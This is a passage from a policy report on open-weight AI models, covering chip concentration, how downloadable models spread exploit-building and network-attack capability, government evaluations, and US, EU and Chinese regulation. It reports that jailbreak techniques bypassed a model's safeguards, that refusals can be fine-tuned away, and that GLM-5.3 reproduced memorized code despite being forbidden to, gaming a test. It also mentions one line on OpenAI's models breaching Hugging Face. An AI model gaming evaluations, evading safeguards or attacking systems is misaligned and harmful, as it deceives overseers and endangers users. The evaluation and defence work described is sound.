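The hardware is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for 41.6% of the leading models in Hugging Face's fall report, and about half of those models do not disclose their training hardware. Among the ones that do, Nvidia's share is therefore around four fifths. A country that replaces an American API with a Chinese model on Nvidia processors still depends on Nvidia.

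Nvidia also agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). At that price, Nvidia is presumably paying for influence over where developers work as well as income. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia has good reason to keep this promise as long as openness helps it sell processors. But researchers also relied on Papers with Code until Meta closed it, and a site with three million models would be much harder to replace.

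Open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it. They free a university or a medium-sized company from depending on any one API, and they put pressure on closed developers to lower their prices. They do much less for people without computers or technical staff, and they leave the companies that make the best chips about as powerful as before.

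## Cyberattack capability in downloadable models

Open weights also spread the ability to break into computers. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. By 2026, hacking had become the main test case in the debate over open releases.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended, such as reading other people's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is an update that corrects it. Writing a good exploit used to take expertise that few people had.

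Researchers can measure a model's cyberattack skill much more directly than its danger in biology, because they can run an exploit on a spare computer and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test a plan for spreading a biological virus, so experts have to grade it on paper.

### Mythos Preview and the head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Selected defenders given access through the company's Project Glasswing programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own staff.

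OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but that model turned out to be bad at the tasks OpenAI was worried about, while Mythos Preview wrote exploits that worked. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible first. Defenders could fix more the longer it took for someone to publish a comparable model that anyone could download.

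OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This mattered less for Anthropic's plan than a downloadable model would have, because OpenAI could still screen requests and close accounts.

### How far behind GLM-5.2 was

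The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at roughly half the cost, and that security researchers were worried. Government testers rated its hacking ability somewhat lower.

The UK institute, AISI, tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. It classed 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. The comparison is weakest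 at the expert level, which matters most but had only eight tasks.

AISI also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must get through the rest. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

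In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI therefore put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't break into the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

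The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result with different tests. One was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 together with the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score rises in stages, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes. The other test, CTF-Archive, has 285 puzzles from a university's security training site. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

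| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI combined these and some older tests into a single ability score. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models that took different sets of tests can be compared on one scale. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so the lag is again about four months.

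The closed models ran with their outer safeguards switched off in these ability tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get. A somewhat weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that does.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's K3 shortly before its weights were released. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had earlier reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2, so differences of a few points mean little. K3 did not reach the top stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

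But UK AISI and CAISI (2026) also found that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. An attacker can simply try again. If each run has a one in ten chance and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 22 runs is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

One success in ten is weak evidence for that estimate, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real company's network, the early failures might expose the attacker. The calculation still shows why an average of 17 steps is a poor guide to safety.

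Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so about 71 V4-Pro runs would cost the same as one Opus run. But V4-Pro was much weaker on this test, and extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same obstacle. On short tasks that both models completed every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

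### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model's full abilities. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says a "trusted access" programme limited the most sensitive functions to these partners and verified users.

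*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing such risks more carefully.

After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so it has over 700 billion parameters and needs the same data-centre hardware. Z.ai released it under its own licence. Some press reports instead describe a 320-billion-parameter model with an MIT licence, which is a smaller version called GLM-5.3 Flash.

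The two-week delay was short compared with the months that Project Glasswing had. Z.ai and its partners, including the security firm Qi An Xin and a Tencent laboratory, used the model to find flaws in software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's count as 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. The delay left little time to repair that many, and most of the projects' owners had no part in the programme.

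Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems stayed on Z.ai's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model includes only the training.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) reported results that put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test built from known vulnerabilities in real software, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's earlier Mythos 5 result. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score. SC Media noted that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

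High scores on tests such as CyberGym don't translate directly into new discoveries. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym measures something other than finding unknown vulnerabilities. In the paper that introduced the test, AI systems produced 759 crashes in real programs, but people checked the crashes by hand and found only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes.

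Others soon confirmed much of Z.ai's account. On 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that in its tests, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic made the most direct comparison. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in portraying open rivals as dangerous. But it also has an interest in looking well ahead of them, and its result agrees with those of two governments and of Z.ai itself.

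The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks instead of single exploits. In 13 scenarios based on real incidents, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once each. It moved from one compromised program to internal services, worked across several machines at once, and wrote and repaired its own tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

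Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Three of 13 is far from mastery, and "at least once" is a lenient standard, but it suits the question because an attacker with several targets needs only some attempts to succeed.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

GLM-5.3's weights were released between four and five months after Mythos Preview was announced, which is near the short end of AISI's range. However, AISI had warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models had just made.

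Part of the spread in the estimates comes from task length. AISI found that open models lagged by four months on short tasks and seven on a long attack. Anthropic's near-tie was on building exploits, which a model can practise thousands of times with immediate feedback, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities in this way. Planning an attack over many hours is harder to practise, so open models will probably take longer to catch up there.

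How far open models appear to lag closed ones also depends on the dates compared. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026, so an open model released in March would have looked closer to the frontier than the same model released in May. The public could not buy Mythos Preview, so counting from its announcement gives a longer lag than counting from the first comparable model on general sale. By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic had a successor model.

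AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. K3's place on CAISI's scale is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

A model's memory of its training data can also inflate its score. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often recalled the original code and could compare it with the altered version. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and used the recalled code only to confirm it. Closed models also use recalled code, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced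 remembered code even though Irregular had expressly forbidden it.

A real attacker can also benefit from code the model memorized in training, at least when targeting popular open-source software. But memorization wouldn't help with a private program absent from the training data, so scores on familiar code probably overstate the danger to companies that write their own software.

### Weak refusals

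CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, and the model refused none. The difference makes sense because the exploit tasks stated no malicious purpose and could well have come from a professional tester. A model trained to refuse all such tasks would be useless to defenders who need to do this work.

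K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and evaluated its own product, so the comparison probably favors Claude.

Other closed models did worse. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. xAI and Google can at least fix a weakness once they know about it.

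Better refusals in GLM-5.3 might have stopped casual users, but not people able to train the refusals out of the model. CAISI stresses that its tests measure only how easily someone can misuse a model by typing requests, so the results show the minimum a determined user can get from it.

### Between the patch and the installation

A patch protects only the people who install it, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to find roughly where the mistake was. Attackers have long used patches in this way, but the work was slow enough that many users had updated before an exploit appeared.

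Suppose half of the remaining users install an update every h days. The share still exposed after t days is then

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

If h is seven days and building an exploit takes three weeks, 2^(−3) or 12.5% of users are still exposed when it is ready. If building it takes one day, about 91% are. For a program with ten million users, that means about 9.1 million possible victims instead of 1.25 million. These numbers are illustrative, and real updates are less regular. Browsers often update themselves within days, while a hospital may leave a machine without updates for years because it can't risk a failed restart.

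AI has shortened the time attackers need to turn a patch into a working exploit. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (an N-day is a vulnerability that already has a patch) reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox patches, built working exploits for eight of them on its own. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the source code is not available, it produced complete attacks for eight, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when their safeguards were off.

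An attacker would still have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic thinks that a lack of expertise once slowed exploit-building more than any other step, and that this obstacle has largely gone.

Epoch AI used an open model, GLM-5.3, to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any vulnerable Firefox user who merely visited it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls the exercise a good example of how many things have to go right for an attack. The attacker has to get people to visit the page, and those people must be using a vulnerable browser. Criminals are experienced at luring people to web pages, so much of the protection depends on how quickly browsers are updated.

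Even good defensive work adds to this problem. When defenders find and patch thousands of vulnerabilities, each patch gives anyone with a capable model a hint about the flaw it fixes. Chmura forecast in April that attacks on known but unpatched vulnerabilities would increase over the following months. Keeping a model closed helps little once an open one can be used to analyze the same patches, but installing patches faster helps whichever model the attacker uses.

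### Attackers and defenders

Anthropic says GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but accepts that the model can also help people secure their systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open models that hack as well, or nearly as well, as the best available models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploit work, and both would gain if customers or governments came to distrust free competing models.

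Some people with no commercial stake in this market were worried sooner. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single difficult task holds most criminal groups back. They would gain more from an assistant that can work continuously, helps with every task from breaking in to moving through the victim's network, and runs on private machines where no company monitors its use. A model can help in this way without finding brilliant new exploits, so GLM-5.2 might help criminals more than a stronger model they can't get.

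This is a good argument about ordinary crime, and it shows a limit of the capability lag as a measure. Defenders can use the lag to predict when the newest skills will become widely available, but not when a model will be good enough for the kinds of attack criminals already profit from. An open model could reach that point while still months behind the most capable models. However, GLM-5.2 needs several expensive processors, and a criminal who rents them from a cloud company leaves at least a payment record.

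When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, called this overstated.

An open model has advantages in such an emergency. A company under attack needs to examine hostile code, which a hosted model may refuse to discuss, and it may not want to send confidential records to an outside firm. In this case, one of the obvious firms to ask was the source of the attack. But the report doesn't establish how much GLM-5.2 contributed, or whether Hugging Face would have coped without it. Hugging Face's business also includes hosting open models, so it employs people who know how to run them, while a school or a small town's water company probably has no one who does.

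Defenders therefore need more than access to a model. An attacker can target organisations that have not updated their software, while defenders have to get the fix to all of them. Open models help most where someone can act on what they find, for example in a large company or a well-run software project. Elsewhere, they may only add to the list of known problems.

A writer in Lawfare argues for giving up on containment. The writer expects everyone to have a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." Governments, the writer argues, should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of private companies. The advice to strengthen defences holds under almost any forecast, but delaying the spread of these models is still useful. If it takes a year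 to repair a country's most important systems, four months of warning allows time for a third of the work, and a longer delay would allow more.

### Has the predicted harm arrived?

According to Blanco, who cites Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued that day that the warnings were failing. In Lambert's view, people who spoke of Mythos as a kind of weapon had in effect made a testable prediction, and little had visibly changed now that an open model had reached that level. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because the leak would have sped up an existing trend in attacks without causing a sudden break.

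Within weeks, software makers disclosed many critical vulnerabilities, including one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. Reports of successful hacks also increased, and people began to call the month "Black October". At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

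On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it and to not being a security expert. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change coming to how the industry works with software, though the word still seemed to suit people who, like Lambert, had already expected difficulties. Lambert also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

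The events of October don't clearly support either side. People often report vulnerabilities so that the owner can fix them, so we would expect a surge in disclosures if defenders were using AI well. But each disclosure also gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users install a patch. The successful hacks are more worrying, but Lambert does not link any of them to an open model, and criminals were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before language models could write code.

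Tracing an attack to a particular model is very hard. Exploit code doesn't normally include the name of the model that wrote it, and the attacker may have edited it or used several models. When someone runs an open model on private hardware, its developer has no record of the requests. Investigators would usually need to seize the computer, find evidence the attacker carelessly left in the code, or catch the attacker talking about the attack.

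For that reason, the lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose investigators manage to trace one in twenty of the attacks that rely on an open model. After n such attacks, the chance that they have traced none is

0.95ⁿ

If one in twenty attacks is traced, the chance that none of 20 attacks would be traced is 36%, so a couple of dozen could easily have gone unnoticed. For 100 attacks the chance is 0.6%. The one-in-twenty rate is a guess, and tracing takes time, so a count made after six weeks will miss attacks that investigators trace later. Still, the lack of reported cases up to early October is reasonable evidence against a large number of serious attacks with GLM-5.3, though it is very weak evidence against a modest increase.

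Known cases also disproportionately involve closed models. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude to carry out much of an attack. It could do so because Claude ran on servers where the company could see their requests. A count of publicly documented attacks will therefore overstate how dangerous closed models are compared with open ones.

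## Laws and government policy on open release

Governments can't retrieve model weights once they are published and will often struggle to trace misuse to a particular model, so lawmakers have concentrated on developers and on the period before release. As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had no general ban on publishing weights.

### Washington asks for evidence

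In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government how they were protecting the weights and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The requirement applied whether or not a company planned to publish the weights, and the order did not prohibit publishing them.

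A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is less than two fifths of the general limit.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting these models or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, but this advice placed no requirements on developers. The approach works only if warning of a risk comes before the release of weights that pose it. Closed models can often provide that warning because they are usually some months ahead of open ones.

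President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had issued an export rule that required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The new administration dropped the rule in May.

### California's shutdown clause

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and be able to shut the model down completely.

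Critics of the early drafts said the shutdown clause would outlaw open models, because no developer can switch off other people's copies. Wiener narrowed the clause so that developers would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

The rules on derivatives would have been a greater burden. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a fine-tuned version unless someone else had fine-tuned it using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of at least $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Since no known safeguard reliably survives tampering, an open developer would have needed to show that its model was acceptably safe even without safeguards.

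Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts open models from some duties, but only if they were trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

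| Duty | Open model below the threshold | Open model above it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, incident reports and security | No | Yes |

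To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. European Commission guidelines exclude licences that allow only research, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement. An MIT-licensed model such as GLM-5.2 can therefore qualify, but Kimi K3 can't, because its licence requires large sellers to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

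Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Llama 3.1's largest version is almost four times over the limit. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and saw 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining:

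6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the threshold, and R1's later training added only about 5% to the cost. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations is easy to check, but more capable models will fall below it as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can fill this gap by using its power to designate models, if it acts before the weights are public.

Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, this threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on ten million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A person who removes the model's refusals this way therefore has no duties as a model developer, though other laws may apply to how they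 use the result.

If a model is above the threshold, its original developer must consider such changes before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code instead emphasises safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

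In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses, but not these duties. Under the act, the Commission can fine model developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### American promotion and state disclosure laws

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as a strategic asset. It let developers decide whether to publish weights and placed no conditions on doing so. It called for making computing cheaper for start-ups and academics and helping small businesses adopt open models. It also asked the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models.

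California returned to the subject with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires disclosure instead of making developers responsible for derivatives. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release a new model of that size, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does not exempt open models. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the law defines to include making a model available for others to copy or modify.

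New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Neither law specifically bans open releases.

Incident reports will probably contain less information about open models than closed ones, because a developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. Audits should be more useful, since an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised before releasing a model. But the main duties may not apply to a small start-up.

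### The ban that did not happen

The US government can restrict access to a hosted model through the company that runs it, but officials can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

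A month later, the release of Kimi K3 revived older proposals to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The department had also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies had considered advising companies not to use the models, and the White House had considered an order that would let American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials worried about stifling innovation had blocked all these plans, but some of them had since left.

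Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen technology. Republican senator Cotton (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary with concerns about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese AI. On the other side, David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organisations signed a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia said American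 companies should be allowed to use Chinese models and called claims that they contained backdoors a misconception (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main worry was an authoritarian government controlling a powerful model, whose weights it might never publish.

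Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei also doubted that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Both executives have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips, while chip controls and limits on distillation would slow Anthropic's competitors, and compulsory testing might delay those competitors' releases. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, closed laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. This conflicts with Anthropic's account only if the source meant Anthropic. Amodei's argument against the ban is convincing in any case, because a company that obeys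 American law is easy to restrict and was never the main danger.

The administration imposed no ban. In early August it adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework's terms do not restrict open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation.

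Members of Congress turned to narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's draft defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and extend it to derivatives of the models. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

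The proposal that could most directly stop a release came from talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) says in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that software companies were still lobbying in early December to preserve access to open models.

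### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials were also deciding how much openness to allow. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the call for openness as settled policy, because Chinese leaders routinely insist on both development and security.

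On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export techniques for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. It would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

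The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, including K3's existing weights, despite the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. A new open release of a restricted technology could get an automatic licence, which a ministry spokesperson described as allowing export almost as soon as the company reports it. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the spokesperson as saying that selling access to a restricted model through an app or API would not count as exporting it, but installing the model for a customer abroad would.

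*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes rules under which developers could not export large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need permission to export those trained on "important data", whatever their size. The article cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly.

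Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies, and they must keep doing so until final rules take effect. An automatic licence may add only a little paperwork, but officials would learn of a release in advance and have an established way to stop it. Much also depends on how officials classify a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can both repair software and attack it. If they treated its hacking ability as a banned technology, the easier licensing would not help.

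### Restricting chips instead of weights

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies before release, when developers train their models. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in such centres abroad without importing them.

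The rule puts no conditions on publishing weights, but it could reduce the number of strong models available to publish. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A developer with too few chips to serve many customers might also publish its weights and let others host the model, or might keep the model closed to earn more from the computing capacity it has.

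Chips are much easier to control than model weights because a government can inspect a shipment or a data centre. But developers use the same chips to train medical models and hacking models, so chip controls slow both useful and dangerous work.

### Letting test results decide

Under a tiered system, the danger found in tests would determine how open a model may be. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods. Developers would then make a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim about a model's safety with evidence. International standards bodies could eventually take over from the institutes, though they work more slowly than AI develops.

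A developer might publish a model immediately if hostile fine-tuning would add little to its danger. A model that builds working exploits might go first to people who can repair software, and to everyone else some months later. A model that could guide a trained biologist through making a pandemic virus might remain on controlled servers. A developer can't restrict access to a model again after publishing it, so the first decision needs to be cautious.

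Some people who oppose a general ban support the proposal. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models into the American market only if they pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. An article on Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from the duties placed on closed ones. Amodei's plan is similar, and would exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

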